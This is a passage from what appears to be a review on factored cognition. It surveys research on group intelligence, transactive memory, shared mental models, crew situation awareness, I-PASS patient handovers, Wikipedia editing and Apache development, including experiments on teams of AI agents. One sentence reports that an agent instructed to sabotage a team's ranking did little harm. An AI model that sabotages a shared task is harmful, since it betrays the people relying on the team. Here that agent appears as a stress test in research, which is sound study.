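Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) later argued for a more detailed structure in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*. They reanalyzed the same 22 studies and found that a model with three related factors explained the data better than other plausible models. They interpret the factors as collective memory, attention and reasoning, which are roughly how a group keeps track of what its members know, directs their work and settles on goals.

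The three parts can each be strong or weak separately and still contribute to a general ability, so the model is consistent with some of the evidence against a single factor. It does not resolve the complaint about independence, because the data are the same. The model fitted best in established groups, whose members had time to learn to work together. Workers who each have 15 minutes and never meet would not have that time.

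### Two million agents and very few replies

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) drew on this research to test MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. The researchers had their own agents pose as ordinary members and post tasks at three levels of difficulty.

At the hardest level, they posted 2,158 expert questions, of which only 35 received any comments. The discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three of those 35 questions. Two language models that many of the agents ran on got five and seven of them right when working alone.

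The easier tasks show that ability was not the main problem. The researchers posted 103 school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Only ten received a reply from another agent, but 11 of the 12 attempted solutions were correct. They also started 50 threads in which agents only had to continue a sequence of numbers. Thirty-five got no reply, and only six of the 17 comments on the other 15 gave the right next number.

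This study did not test for a general factor, because that would require comparing many societies and it covered only MoltBook. It is also weak evidence against factored cognition, because in factored cognition an organiser assigns each task to a worker who has to answer. The arithmetic result is mildly encouraging, since agents that responded could usually combine facts from several comments. However, they could read the whole problem, and there were only 12 attempts.

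### Workers or the way of joining their work?

If process matters more than skill, designers of a factored system should perhaps spend more effort on how to divide questions and combine answers than on finding better workers. When two systems use identical copies of one model, any lasting difference between them must come from how they organise the work. It is still unclear whether better organisation would help more than a better model.

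Research on c cannot show whether equal speaking turns help a group think or are just common in groups where everyone understands the task, because it mostly records which features go together in groups that converse freely. To find out, researchers would have to assign groups different ways of working at random. The HiddenBench experiments, in which a more structured discussion made groups of the same models far more accurate, came closer to this.

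Even a well-established general factor might not carry over to workers who never converse, because the test by design mixes tasks that need different amounts of coordination. Woolley distinguishes three kinds of work: pooled, such as writing separate chapters of a book; sequential, such as an assembly line; and reciprocal, in which each person's contribution affects everyone else's. Filling in a Sudoku puzzle with several solutions is reciprocal, because each number one member enters limits what the others can enter. A factored system can handle pooled and sequential work without conversation, but it would have to turn reciprocal work into one of those two. A single score averaged over all three kinds does not measure how often that is possible.

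## Studies of who knows what in work teams

In research on collective intelligence, a group's performance depends partly on how well it uses each member's knowledge. Before asking a colleague for help, a person has to know or guess that the colleague can provide it. This is possible because of what psychologists call transactive memory, which is the division of knowledge among a group's members and their shared sense of who knows what. People usually develop it by working or living together, which workers in a factored system never do.

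### Other people as a place to keep things

Daniel Wegner first described transactive memory in couples. In *Transactive Memory*, Wegner (1987) treated it as a modern version of the idea of a group mind. In 1995 he compared it to linking computers into a network and named three processes it depends on: learning who knows what, deciding who should store each new piece of information, and planning where to look for it later.

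Suppose a message about a new tax rule reaches Sam, who forwards it to Rosa because she handles tax. Months later, Tom needs the rule. He never saw the message, but he knows to ask Rosa. Only Rosa had to learn the rule, and Sam and Tom just needed to know who handles what.

People learn who knows what in several ways, according to *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991). With strangers, they start from stereotypes about age or sex. Later they agree on responsibilities, notice what the other person is good at, and remember who had access to the information. For example, whoever took the phone call about Saturday's party probably knows the address.

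### Couples with a new filing system

To find out whether couples really divide up remembering, Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. They randomly kept some couples together and paired other people with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 facts from seven categories, such as food, history and television, for about eight minutes without talking. The experimenters told some pairs which partner should remember which categories. After a five-minute jigsaw puzzle, the partners separated and wrote down what they remembered. A pair's score was the number of items that either partner recalled:

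| Pairs | No instructions | Categories assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

The assignments lowered the couples' score by almost a quarter. Strangers seemed to benefit, but their gain was not statistically significant. Elsewhere the paper gives the strangers' averages as 25.4 and 30.8, again without a significant difference. When neither group had instructions, the couples' advantage over strangers was significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone.

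Couples may have done worse under the new plan because they already had their own system for dividing what to remember. Before or after the memory task, partners separately said which of them knew more about each of the seven categories. Couples agreed on 5.5 categories on average, while strangers, who had to guess from the other person's sex, agreed on 4.0. Wegner and colleagues expected couples to follow the new plan only some of the time, so neither partner would take responsibility for some items.

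The details fit this explanation poorly. People in couples did worst where the old plan and the new one agreed, on categories that the experimenters had assigned to them and in which they already considered themselves the expert. They recalled 17 per cent of these items, compared with 28 per cent for people paired with strangers. Wegner and colleagues suggest that the instruction made people self-conscious about something they normally did without thinking. But the analysis used only 21 pairs, and nobody had predicted the result.

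For factored cognition, the strangers are the more relevant group. Remembering a list is about as easy to divide as mental work can be, yet the strangers got no clear benefit from dividing it. Wegner and colleagues think people need practice before such a division helps. The experiment also tested only half of transactive memory, because partners could not ask each other anything during recall.

### Radios and a list of skills

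Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, either alone or in groups of three. A week later, everyone worked in threes to recall the procedure and then build a radio. People who had trained together stayed in the same group, while those who had trained alone met their partners for the first time. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. The researchers concluded from video recordings that transactive memory explained most of the benefit.

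The benefit of training together seems to come from knowing particular colleagues rather than from learning general lessons about teamwork. In a follow-up published in 1996, Richard Moreland, Linda Argote and Ranjani Krishnan trained some people in groups and then moved them into new groups. These people did no better than those who had trained alone.

That is a problem for a system of interchangeable workers, but a later experiment suggests it is a smaller one. In 2000 Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky trained some people alone and then gave them brief written information about each other's skills. Groups of these people built radios about as well as groups that had trained together, apparently because the information made up for their never having met.

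This is one of the more encouraging results for the factored claim, because an organiser can give a list of skills to people who will never meet. But finding no clear difference between two conditions is weaker evidence than showing that they are equal. The three could also talk while they worked, and the directory listed who was best at each part of building a radio, when everyone had already learned to build the whole thing.

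Somebody also has to create the directory. The experimenters could create one because they had just watched each person do the task. Organisations find this harder, and *Hivemind* (2026) describes how expertise directories go out of date until people stop using them. Like de Prony's formulas, a directory is most worth creating when many people reuse it.

### What surveys of teams measure

Most research outside the laboratory relies on a questionnaire that Kyle Lewis published in 2003. Team members rate 15 statements about three things:

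- **Specialisation:** whether members have different knowledge that the team needs.
- **Credibility:** whether they trust and rely on what the others know.
- **Coordination:** whether they work together smoothly, with little confusion.

Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, warn researchers against overinterpreting these scores, because the questionnaire measures signs that a team probably has a transactive memory, without recording who knows what or how people find it. The three scores are meaningful only in combination, since a team might coordinate well because it has a detailed plan or a strict hierarchy. De Prony's workshop was specialised and well coordinated, but a person adding up columns did not need to know what anyone else knew.

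In a 2003 study, John Austin asked members of established teams at a clothing and sporting-goods company who had which skills, then compared their answers with what those people reported about themselves. Teams did better when members' beliefs about one another were accurate, and accuracy predicted performance better than the other features he measured. Mistaken beliefs about who knows what may be worse than none, since they lead people to take questions to teammates who cannot answer them.

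Reviews that combine many studies, such as those by Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus in 2010 and by Daniel Bachrach and colleagues in 2019, also link transactive memory to better performance. *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) reports a large experiment in which 109 groups of four wrote a small program and then suggested improvements to it. The groups' scores on a transactive memory questionnaire correlated at −0.34 with the number of errors in their programs and at 0.19 with the number of useful new features they proposed. The scores accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in errors and 4 per cent of the variation in features, and the second correlation was not significant at the usual level.

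Even these figures may exaggerate how much transactive memory helps. Group members filled in the questionnaire after finishing both tasks, and people who have just seen their program work are likely to say that the team was well coordinated. Pooling more surveys does not solve this problem. The radio experiments are better evidence of cause because researchers decided who trained together and who received the list of skills. But they involved only small groups doing an assembly job with a known procedure.

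Lewis and Herndon add that transactive memory should help most when a task divides into parts that need different skills, members share a goal, and people can show that an answer is correct. They leave these predictions for others to test. If the predictions are right, specialists on a team gain most from knowing one another on the tasks that are easiest to split up. A team's success in dividing its work would then not show that strangers could do the same.

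### When one member leaves

Shared knowledge of who knows what can become a handicap when a group's membership changes. In a 2007 experiment, Lewis and colleagues replaced one member of some groups that had learned an assembly task together. According to Argote and colleagues' summary, these groups did worse than both groups that kept all their members and groups made up entirely of new combinations of people. The remaining members tended to ignore what the newcomer could contribute and expected that person to fill the gap left by the old member.

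Lewis and Herndon report that the damage came mainly from how members used and exchanged knowledge, and less from gaps in the group's knowledge. When the experimenters prompted groups to stop and think about what each member knew, groups with a newcomer did better than groups whose membership had not changed.

Argote and colleagues' programming experiment also tested whether the communication network matters. The experimenters gave each member of a four-person group special information about a different program module, but didn't tell them that the others' information differed. Members could communicate only by instant message. In some groups everyone could write to everyone, and in others all messages went through one person. After the groups had practised for 30 minutes, the experimenters replaced one member of some groups with a newcomer who had the same special information but had never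 practised with a group.

| Effect of replacing a member | Everyone connected | One person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the program | 0.7 more | 1.6 fewer |
| Useful new features proposed | 1.3 fewer | 1.4 more |
| Questionnaire score (average 52.8) | 2.7 lower | 2.0 higher |

The difference between the two networks was statistically significant on all three measures, although the 0.7 extra errors could easily be due to chance. Argote and colleagues argue that fully connected groups had fitted their way of working to particular people, so a newcomer could not see how things were done. In the centralised groups, anyone could understand the arrangement at once, and the other members sent newcomers a larger share of their messages.

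A tree of workers has this kind of fixed arrangement at every join, which should make people easy to replace. But intact groups developed a stronger transactive memory when everyone could talk to everyone, averaging 55.1 against 50.9 for the centralised groups. An organiser who makes workers replaceable may therefore lose some of what members of a stable team would learn about each other.

### AI systems that are told who the expert is

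Researchers have begun to ask whether AI systems can take part in a transactive memory. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who regularly use AI at work. The interviewees said they had learned what the AI was good at and which of its answers to check, but the AI lost anything it had picked up about their own expertise when they opened a new chat. One called it "always like a restart". The sample is too small to show how common this problem is, and products that save information between chats may avoid it.

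An AI system may also help only teams that already work well. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a study by Bienefeld and colleagues of intensive-care teams that could consult an AI diagnostic agent. Treating the agent as a source of knowledge was associated with more new hypotheses and more speaking up, but only in teams that were already performing better.

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a directory in teams of only AI agents. Four agents had to rank 15 items by how useful they would be to survivors of a crash on the Moon or a yacht fire at sea. One agent received the experts' reasoning about every item. The agents discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted.

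Telling the team who the expert was made almost no difference. On the Moon task, the team's ranking error was 79 per cent higher than the expert's when nobody identified the expert and 82 per cent higher when the team was told. On the yacht task, the figures were 56 and 59 per cent. In earlier experiments, by contrast, human teams reliably matched their best member once they knew who it was.

The transcripts suggest that teams fell behind their experts because members compromised instead of deferring. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was not very useful because spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon task, teams whose members proposed more compromises fell further behind their expert (a correlation of 0.55), while those that deferred more stayed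 closer. But compromise also meant that a single agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did little harm.

These were small, older models, and stronger ones made better use of a directory. In a second set of tests, teams of different models answered exam questions. Telling them which member was the expert on each question raised their score from 28 to 36 per cent on a very hard general exam and from 63 to 75 per cent on a mathematics test. The best single model scored lower on both, at 29 and 73.5 per cent. But Pappu and colleagues identified the expert by checking which models had done best on that question, which is possible only when the answer is already known.

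An organiser who knows which agent is the right expert can skip the discussion and send the question to that agent alone, as a factored system normally would.

### Workers who are all the same and remember nothing

Copies of one model all start with the same knowledge, so a directory of their skills would have the same entry for every copy. The radio groups gained from knowing who was best at each part, but identical copies cannot gain in this way. They also cannot have the problem that Lewis and colleagues found, because they have no old division of knowledge for a new copy to disrupt.

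Copies do become different once they start working, because each reads something the others have not. If one reads a contract and another reads a set of accounts, the organiser needs to know which copy read what. If both stop existing when they hand in their answers, only what they wrote down is left, and the organiser needs to know where it is.

Stored records can help workers who never met the person or agent that made them. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, Kim, He and colleagues (2026) saved step-by-step records of how AI agents carried out household tasks in a simulation and jobs on websites. A search engine replaced the directory of who knows what, and newly started agents that could use it to search the records did better and needed fewer steps, without any joint training.

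This works well when a new task resembles an old one, because the new agent then knows what to search for, but it is harder with a question nobody has asked before. If the organiser's directory must fit within Ought's 650-character limit, a list of 100 workers leaves about six characters for each. Grouping them under headings would save space, but a fact about the river might then be filed under "contracts", where nobody would look for it.

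Unlike a record, a colleague can also adapt an answer to the person asking. When Tom asks about the tax rule, Rosa can ask what he needs it for and tell him that it does not apply to his client. If he had only her written record, he would need another worker to read it and advise him, and that worker would know only what Rosa had thought to write down.

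## Simulator and field studies of shared understanding in crews

Members of a team with a good transactive memory don't have to learn what their colleagues already know. Researchers who study crews that must act within seconds have been more interested in the knowledge that everyone on the crew shares. A worker who sees only one piece of a job lacks this shared knowledge, so the claim that thought can be split into pieces is doubtful for any work that depends on it.

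### Coordinating without talking

Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas noticed that members of expert military teams often coordinated without speaking. In 1993 they and Sharolyn Converse attributed this to a shared mental model, an understanding of the task and the team that members hold in common. It covers the equipment, the job, how members work together, and what each member is like. Later researchers usually combine these four areas into a task model and a team model.

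Bisbey and colleagues give the example of a surgical team whose nurses and doctors anticipate each other's needs. Suppose a surgeon is about to cut near an artery. To have a clamp ready, the nurse has to know what comes next in the operation and how this surgeon likes to work. Lim and Klein (2006) explain that shared models should help most when time is short and people have little chance to talk.

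### Measuring what two pilots have in common

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, tested the idea on 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew combat missions in a computer simulation. Each student separately rated how closely parts of the task were related to each other, and did the same for aspects of teamwork. The researchers then calculated how well the partners' ratings matched.

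*Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes the method in detail. Participants see the same concepts along the top and side of a grid and rate every pair from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). Eight concepts make 28 pairs. Here are invented ratings of four pairs by three pilots:

| Pair of concepts | Pilot A | Pilot B | Pilot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the enemy / watch for enemy planes | 7 | 6 | 2 |
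| Protect your teammate / watch for enemy planes | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Find the enemy / control landing | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Protect your teammate / control landing | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The correlation between A's ratings and B's is 0.87, so these two have similar models. Between A and C it is −0.69. The score measures only similarity, so two pilots who make the same mistakes match perfectly.

Mathieu and colleagues found that pairs with more similar task or team models worked together better and performed better in later missions. Differences in teamwork statistically accounted for the whole link between similar models and performance, which fits the theory that similar models help people coordinate. But the researchers did not assign models at random. Two attentive students might both learn the game well, and that would make them fly well and give similar ratings.

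It is also unclear how far different studies measure the same thing. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* compared three common methods in 96 pairs who played a flight game. Players rated how related a set of concepts were, put the concepts in order, and rated how each affected the others. Each method produced a score for how similar the two partners' answers were. The strongest correlation between any two of these scores was only 0.26, after one scale was reversed so that high scores meant similarity on both. The scores based on order did not correlate significantly with either of the others.

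### How large the advantage is

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, combined 23 studies of shared models, leaving out transactive memory. After correcting for measurement error, they found an average correlation of 0.22 with how well teams worked together and 0.33 with how well they performed, so shared models accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in performance. One study in their tables, apparently the one by Mathieu and colleagues, covered 56 groups and had smaller correlations of 0.17 and 0.14 respectively.

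Their larger review from the same year, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, distinguishes how similar teammates' mental models are from how accurate they are. Similarity correlated at 0.30 with performance overall, but at 0.25 with objective measures, such as the number of targets destroyed. Raters may score a team higher partly because its members seem to think alike.

Shared knowledge correlated more strongly with teamwork on highly interdependent tasks (0.34) than on moderately interdependent ones (0.21), as one would expect if it matters most when members depend heavily on each other. Its correlation with performance was lower on highly interdependent tasks (0.28) than on moderately interdependent ones (0.38), though the margins of error overlap. The review found no studies of tasks with low interdependence. Factored cognition is meant to turn hard problems into such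 tasks, so these averages do not show how much its workers would lose by lacking shared knowledge.

Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) later added newer studies to the 2010 data. Transactive memory had predicted performance better than shared knowledge in the original data, but shared knowledge was the better predictor in the enlarged set.

Results from real workplaces are less consistent. Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, studied 306 air traffic controllers at 47 airports. Neither of two kinds of shared model had a significant direct relationship with safety or efficiency, although the combination of the two predicted both. With only 47 airports, the study had about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so its failure to find a direct relationship is weak evidence against the theory.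 The combined effect was unexpected, so it also gives the theory little support until another study replicates it.

Hoeft (2006), in *Investigating The Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination In Teams*, tested the claim about silent coordination more directly. Sixty pairs planned routes for an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle, which required them to exchange information. The best predictor of whether people began to coordinate without being asked was how well they themselves understood the task, while the similarity of the partners' understanding mattered less. Pairs tended to talk more when they were wrong about whether they saw the task in the same way.

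Hoeft's result suggests that an organiser of divided work need not make everyone think alike, but each partner still needs a good model of the task beyond their own part. For example, a person who does not know that the ground vehicle needs a clear road has no reason to report a blocked one.

### Tired crews that had just flown together

In *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, Foushee and colleagues (1986) set out to study fatigue in airline pilots. Twenty crews flew a realistic simulated trip in a twin-engine jet. Half had just finished three days of short flights, and the other half had just had several days off.

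The crews that came straight from work were more tired, as expected, but an expert observer rated their flying as better, probably because most of them had just spent days flying together. When the researchers regrouped the data by whether crew members had recently flown together, the familiar crews had made fewer serious errors.

Pilots were not randomly assigned to familiar or unfamiliar partners, and crews straight from a trip had also flown more recently. With only twenty crews, it is hard to separate the effect of familiarity from that of recent practice or other differences between the crews. Still, fatigue should have made the familiar crews perform worse.

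Accident records are consistent with this. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed major airline accidents in which crew errors had played a part. For 15 of the accidents, it knew how long the pilots had been flying together, and 11 of those happened on the crew's first day together. If every trip lasted three days, with the same number of flights each day, one would expect about five. But the Board lacked this information for more than half of the accidents it reviewed.

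Foushee's familiar crews talked more than the unfamiliar ones. Knowing a colleague may make it easier to speak up and to understand a short remark, without removing the need to talk. Two experiments with command-and-control teams in Rasker, Post and Schraagen's *Effects of two types of intra-team feedback* (2000) had compatible results. Teams did better when members could comment on each other's work as it happened than when they could only discuss it afterwards, though both helped.

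In a factored system, knowledge of a colleague's habits is harder to pass on than a missing fact. An organiser can write down that a plane is low on fuel, but would find it harder to record that the first officer usually understates a problem, which a captain learns by flying with that person for two days.

### Who has to be aware of what?

A mental model is knowledge that people bring to a task, while situation awareness is their grasp of what is happening now and what will happen next. A pilot's mental model includes how the fuel system works, and the pilot's situation awareness includes knowing that the left tank is nearly empty. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, describe how teams use mental models to produce situation awareness.

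Researchers disagree about what it means for a team to be aware. Mica Endsley starts with individuals, who notice things, understand them and predict what will follow. In her account, a team has good situation awareness if every member has the awareness their own job requires. Two members need the same information only where their jobs overlap. For example, a pilot and an air traffic controller both need to know the plane's altitude, but the controller does not normally need its engine temperature.

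Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues instead treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and instruments, much as Hutchins says that a cockpit remembers its speeds. They argue that the people in the system need compatible views, not identical ones. When a plane descends through 8,000 feet, the pilot may think about slowing down, while the controller thinks about the aircraft above it, which can now descend too. They use the same altitude for different purposes, and giving them the same understanding would not help.

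The two camps also measure awareness differently. Endsley's best-known method is to freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask people about the situation. Researchers can mark the answers right or wrong, but the method can penalise a pilot for forgetting a number normally in view on a dial. Stanton and Salmon's group use conversations and interviews to map which information each person uses and how it passes between them. Their maps include the dial, but it is harder to tell from a map whether the team has misunderstood something.

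Endsley (1999) used a simulated aircraft-defence task to test whether shared mental models and shared displays improve team awareness. In related work published in 2000, Cheryl Bolstad and Endsley found that people did better when they could see selected information from a teammate's screen, but seeing the whole screen added to their workload and could make performance worse. This finding supports Endsley's view that teammates' awareness should overlap only where their jobs do, but it fits Stanton and Salmon's account equally well.

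Linda Sorensen and Stanton reported in 2013 that teams of five with higher distributed awareness did better on their task. They arranged the teams in several communication networks, including those Leavitt had used, and teams in the Y network did best. The researchers did not control the level of awareness, so success on the task may have raised it.

In 2022 Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues combined the results of dozens of studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.26 between situation awareness and performance. This suggests that a high awareness score, however researchers define it, does not reliably predict good performance. Most research in this field measures individuals, so the finding does not settle the argument about teams.

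Stanton and Salmon's account seems to fit factored cognition better, because no single worker has to understand the whole situation. But the people they study pass information to each other as events unfold. On either account, someone has to know where the jobs overlap. Bolstad and Endsley knew because they had designed both jobs.

### Handing over a patient

A flight crew can often stay together until the flight is over, but hospital patients stay longer than any doctor's shift, so doctors have to pass on unfinished work and the information needed to continue it. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues published a large study of whether a standard format could make these handovers safer. The doctors were residents, who are qualified but still training in a specialty, in the children's departments of nine North American hospitals.

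The format is called I-PASS after its five parts. The example is invented:

| Part | What the doctor finishing a shift might say |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | "She's stable, but keep a close eye on her." |
| Patient summary | "Six years old, admitted last night with asthma, breathing more easily since noon." |
| Action list | "Check her oxygen level at eight." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | "She got worse quickly last time. If she needs more oxygen, call the senior doctor at once." |
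| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions. |

The researchers counted errors for six months before the change and six months after it, with six months in between to introduce the programme. The two periods therefore covered roughly the same time of year, which matters because new residents start in summer and many childhood illnesses are seasonal. Nurses searched records and reports for possible errors, and doctors classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

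| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% fewer |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% fewer |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | not significant |

This is one fewer case of preventable harm for about every 70 admissions. Handovers took no longer, at about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no control group, so something else may have improved the hospitals during the same year. The hospitals started at different times, which makes a single outside event a less likely explanation. If patients had been less ill in the second period, unpreventable harm should also have fallen noticeably, but it did not. Still, errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

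The format's share of the improvement is harder to determine because the programme also included a workshop, role-playing practice, observation and feedback from senior doctors, and a campaign to make handovers a priority. A hospital that only printed the five headings on a form might benefit much less.

Later studies broadly support the programme, though the evidence on harm is weaker. In 2018 Brian Parent and colleagues reported a trial in which eight intensive care units adopted a version of I-PASS in random order. Doctors were less likely to say that a poor handover had left them unprepared, but the researchers found no change in how long patients stayed in intensive care. In 2023 Starmer and colleagues reported that harmful events related to handovers fell by 47 per cent in a study covering 32 hospitals and several medical specialties. This figure relied on residents' own reports, which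 their recent training may have influenced.

### What a fixed format can carry

The research on crews suggests that shared context helps them, while I-PASS suggests that a format can supply some of that context to a person who was not there. These findings are compatible if the format partly substitutes for shared experience. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a more recent meta-analysis, supports this interpretation because it found that team cognition mattered most for performance when the team's composition, leadership, structure or technology offered few substitutes for it.

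The contingency plans are the part most relevant to factored cognition. A list of facts and tasks would leave the incoming doctor to work out which changes are dangerous. The outgoing doctor who writes "if she needs more oxygen" passes on a conclusion drawn from watching the patient all day. This partly solves the problem Yu and colleagues identified, that a note can omit something needed only at a later step. The outgoing doctor still has to foresee that the patient might get worse, and can do so because they know the whole case.

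When the incoming doctor summarizes what they were told, the sender has a chance to notice a misunderstanding, as happens when the recorder on a ship's bridge repeats each bearing aloud. The summary takes only a few seconds, but both people have to be present, so a worker who has handed in an answer and left cannot correct a misunderstanding of it.

I-PASS also suits patient handoffs unusually well because every patient has a condition, a plan and things that could go wrong. Someone investigating a new scientific question has no such standard list, and may not discover which headings the note needed until halfway through the work.

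Residents don't work under a strict context limit either. At 150 words a minute, two and a half minutes of speech is about 375 words, nearly four times what the judges in Ought's experiments could read. The incoming doctor can also consult the medical record, examine the patient and phone a colleague. Above all, both doctors have spent years learning medicine, so "keep a close eye on her" conveys far more to the incoming doctor than to a stranger, who would need to know what to look for, how often to look and what would count as getting worse.

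## Records of Wikipedia and open-source software

Unlike doctors handing over a patient, who share years of training, people who edit Wikipedia or repair open-source software often have no training in common and never meet. Anyone may read, copy and change open-source code. Thousands of these contributors still produce work that millions of people use. Nearly every edit leaves a dated record, so researchers can track who did what over many years.

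### Wikipedia's growing overhead

Aniket Kittur, Bongwon Suh, Bryan Pendleton and Ed Chi used the edit history of the English Wikipedia to measure how much work goes into articles. The share of edits that changed an article fell from more than 90 per cent in 2001 to about 70 per cent by mid-2006. The other edits were to discussions, user pages and pages about policy and procedure. Editors also spent a growing share of their effort on reverts, which undo someone else's change. In *He says, she says*, a talk about this research, Chi (2007) described the trend as a rise in coordination work across the whole encyclopedia.

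For every 100 edits to articles, the number of other edits rose from about 11 to about 43. Counting edits is a crude way to measure effort, since a one-line comment counts as much as a new page of text. Some of the other edits also save work later, because once editors have agreed what counts as a reliable source, they can apply the rule to thousands of articles.

In 2008 Kittur and Robert Kraut found that adding editors to a Wikipedia article improved it only if the editors coordinated in a suitable way. Discussion improved articles with few editors but made those with many editors worse. Large groups did better when a few editors did most of the work and so set the direction for the rest.

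A year later, *Coordination in Collective Intelligence*, by Kittur, Lee and Kraut, looked at which kinds of work suffer. An editor can add a singer's date of birth without reading the rest of the article, but has to read all of it to make it read well. In a first sample of 20 articles about American rock singers, those with more editors covered more material by a computer's count, though not by a human rating. They also seemed less readable, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

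The second, much larger sample consisted of 230 articles that experienced Wikipedians had reviewed. Kittur and colleagues sorted the reviewers' 4,601 suggestions into independent problems, which included missing facts, citations and pictures, and interdependent ones, which included poor organisation, bias and inconsistent style. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally editors had shared the work. It is 0 if everyone makes the same number of edits and approaches 1 if one person makes nearly all of them. If one of four editors makes 97 edits and the others make one each, it is 0.72.

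Let g be an article's Gini coefficient and ḡ the average for all the articles. Their estimates imply that each doubling of the number of editors changed the interdependent share of the problems by

0.016 − 0.127 × (g − ḡ)

At average concentration, this is a rise of 1.6 percentage points each time the number of editors doubles, so an article with 800 editors would have a share 6.4 points higher than one with 50. The rise disappears if the coefficient is about 0.13 above average. Concentration had no clear benefit by itself, but it seemed to help by making the other editors' work more useful. Kittur and colleagues suggest that the core provides an outline for others to fill in.

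The result fits the theory that interdependence makes large groups less effective, but it has other possible explanations. The share of interdependent problems can rise because editors have already fixed the independent ones, even if the interdependent ones are no worse. A disputed subject may attract both more editors and more complaints about bias. About half of the comments that the researchers classed as interdependent concerned conventions such as date formats, which one person can correct throughout an article.

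Wikipedia may also be unusual. *Beyond Wikipedia* (Kittur and Kraut, 2010) examined more than 6,000 other wikis. Discussion and concentrated editing seemed to become better at containing conflict as these wikis grew, contrary to what the researchers expected from earlier work.

### Brooks's law

Software managers had met the same difficulty decades earlier. Brooks observed that adding people to a late project makes it later, which programmers now call Brooks's law. This can happen even without the extra conversations Brooks counted, because newcomers have to learn the job from people who would otherwise be doing it.

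Suppose three programmers have nine person-weeks of work left and will finish in three weeks. Their manager hires two more people, and each newcomer takes up all of one programmer's time for the first two weeks. Only the third programmer gets anything done in those weeks, which leaves seven person-weeks of work for five people. They finish in 3.4 weeks instead of 3. With 30 person-weeks left, the same two newcomers would cut the time from 10 weeks to 7.6. The law is therefore about projects near their end, as the word "late" suggests.

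Open-source projects should be very vulnerable to this problem, since new people keep arriving and many contribute once and leave. The record of the Apache web server, a program that sends web pages to browsers, shows how one project coped.

### Fifteen developers and three thousand reporters

By the late 1990s more than half of all websites ran on the Apache web server, although its developers were part-time volunteers who communicated by email. Mockus, Fielding and Herbsleb reconstructed about three years of the project's history from archived emails, code changes and fault reports in *A Case Study of Open Source Software Development* (2000). Fielding had been a core developer since the project began.

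| Kind of work | People who did it | Share done by the 15 busiest |
|---|---|---|
| All changes to the code | 388 | 83% |
| Changes that fixed a reported fault | 182 | 66% |
| Reporting faults | about 3,060 | 5% |

The 15 busiest programmers also wrote 88 per cent of the new lines of code, but only three of them were among the 15 people who reported the most faults.

Mockus and colleagues explain the pattern by how much each kind of work can interfere with other people's. Reporting a fault cannot break anything, so any number of people can do it at once. Repairing a fault usually affects little else. A new feature may affect a great deal, and the people writing new features need fairly detailed knowledge of each other's work. Mockus and colleagues propose that this limits a core to between 10 and 15 people, with about ten times as many people repairing faults and about ten times as many as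 that reporting them.

They had expected the core developers to avoid conflicts by dividing the program up, with one person responsible for each file. But of the 42 files with more than 30 changes, 20 had at least four developers who each made over a tenth of the changes. The developers kept track of one another by email instead. Every change automatically produced a message showing exactly what was new, and the whole core was responsible for checking these messages. This gave them a horizon of observation as wide as the one on a ship's bridge, though they read each other's work instead of overhearing it.

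Users can write fault reports as a separate subtask, without ever having seen the code, but the reports tended to be more useful when the writer knew more about the larger task. Only 591 of the 3,975 reports, about 15 per cent, led to a change, and the project relied on one or two volunteers to sort through them. Developers gave priority to problems raised on their own mailing list, partly because people who knew the project were more likely to include the information needed to analyse the fault.

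Dividing the work also required a suitable program design. In 1995 the group replaced its original code with a design by one member, Robert Thau, that separated the core of the server from optional features, which other people could write as modules and distribute themselves. The study left out more than a hundred such modules, many of them longer than the core server. The 15 busiest programmers therefore wrote most of the server but a much smaller share of all the code people used with it.

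Whether Apache had more faults than commercial software depends on when one counts them. After release, users found 2.6 faults in Apache for every thousand lines of new code, compared with 0.1 to 0.7 in four commercial telecommunications projects. But the companies had put their code through system testing before release, while Apache left that testing to its users. If one includes the faults found during system testing, three of the commercial projects had 5.7 to 6.9 per thousand lines. Apache also had far more users to find faults.

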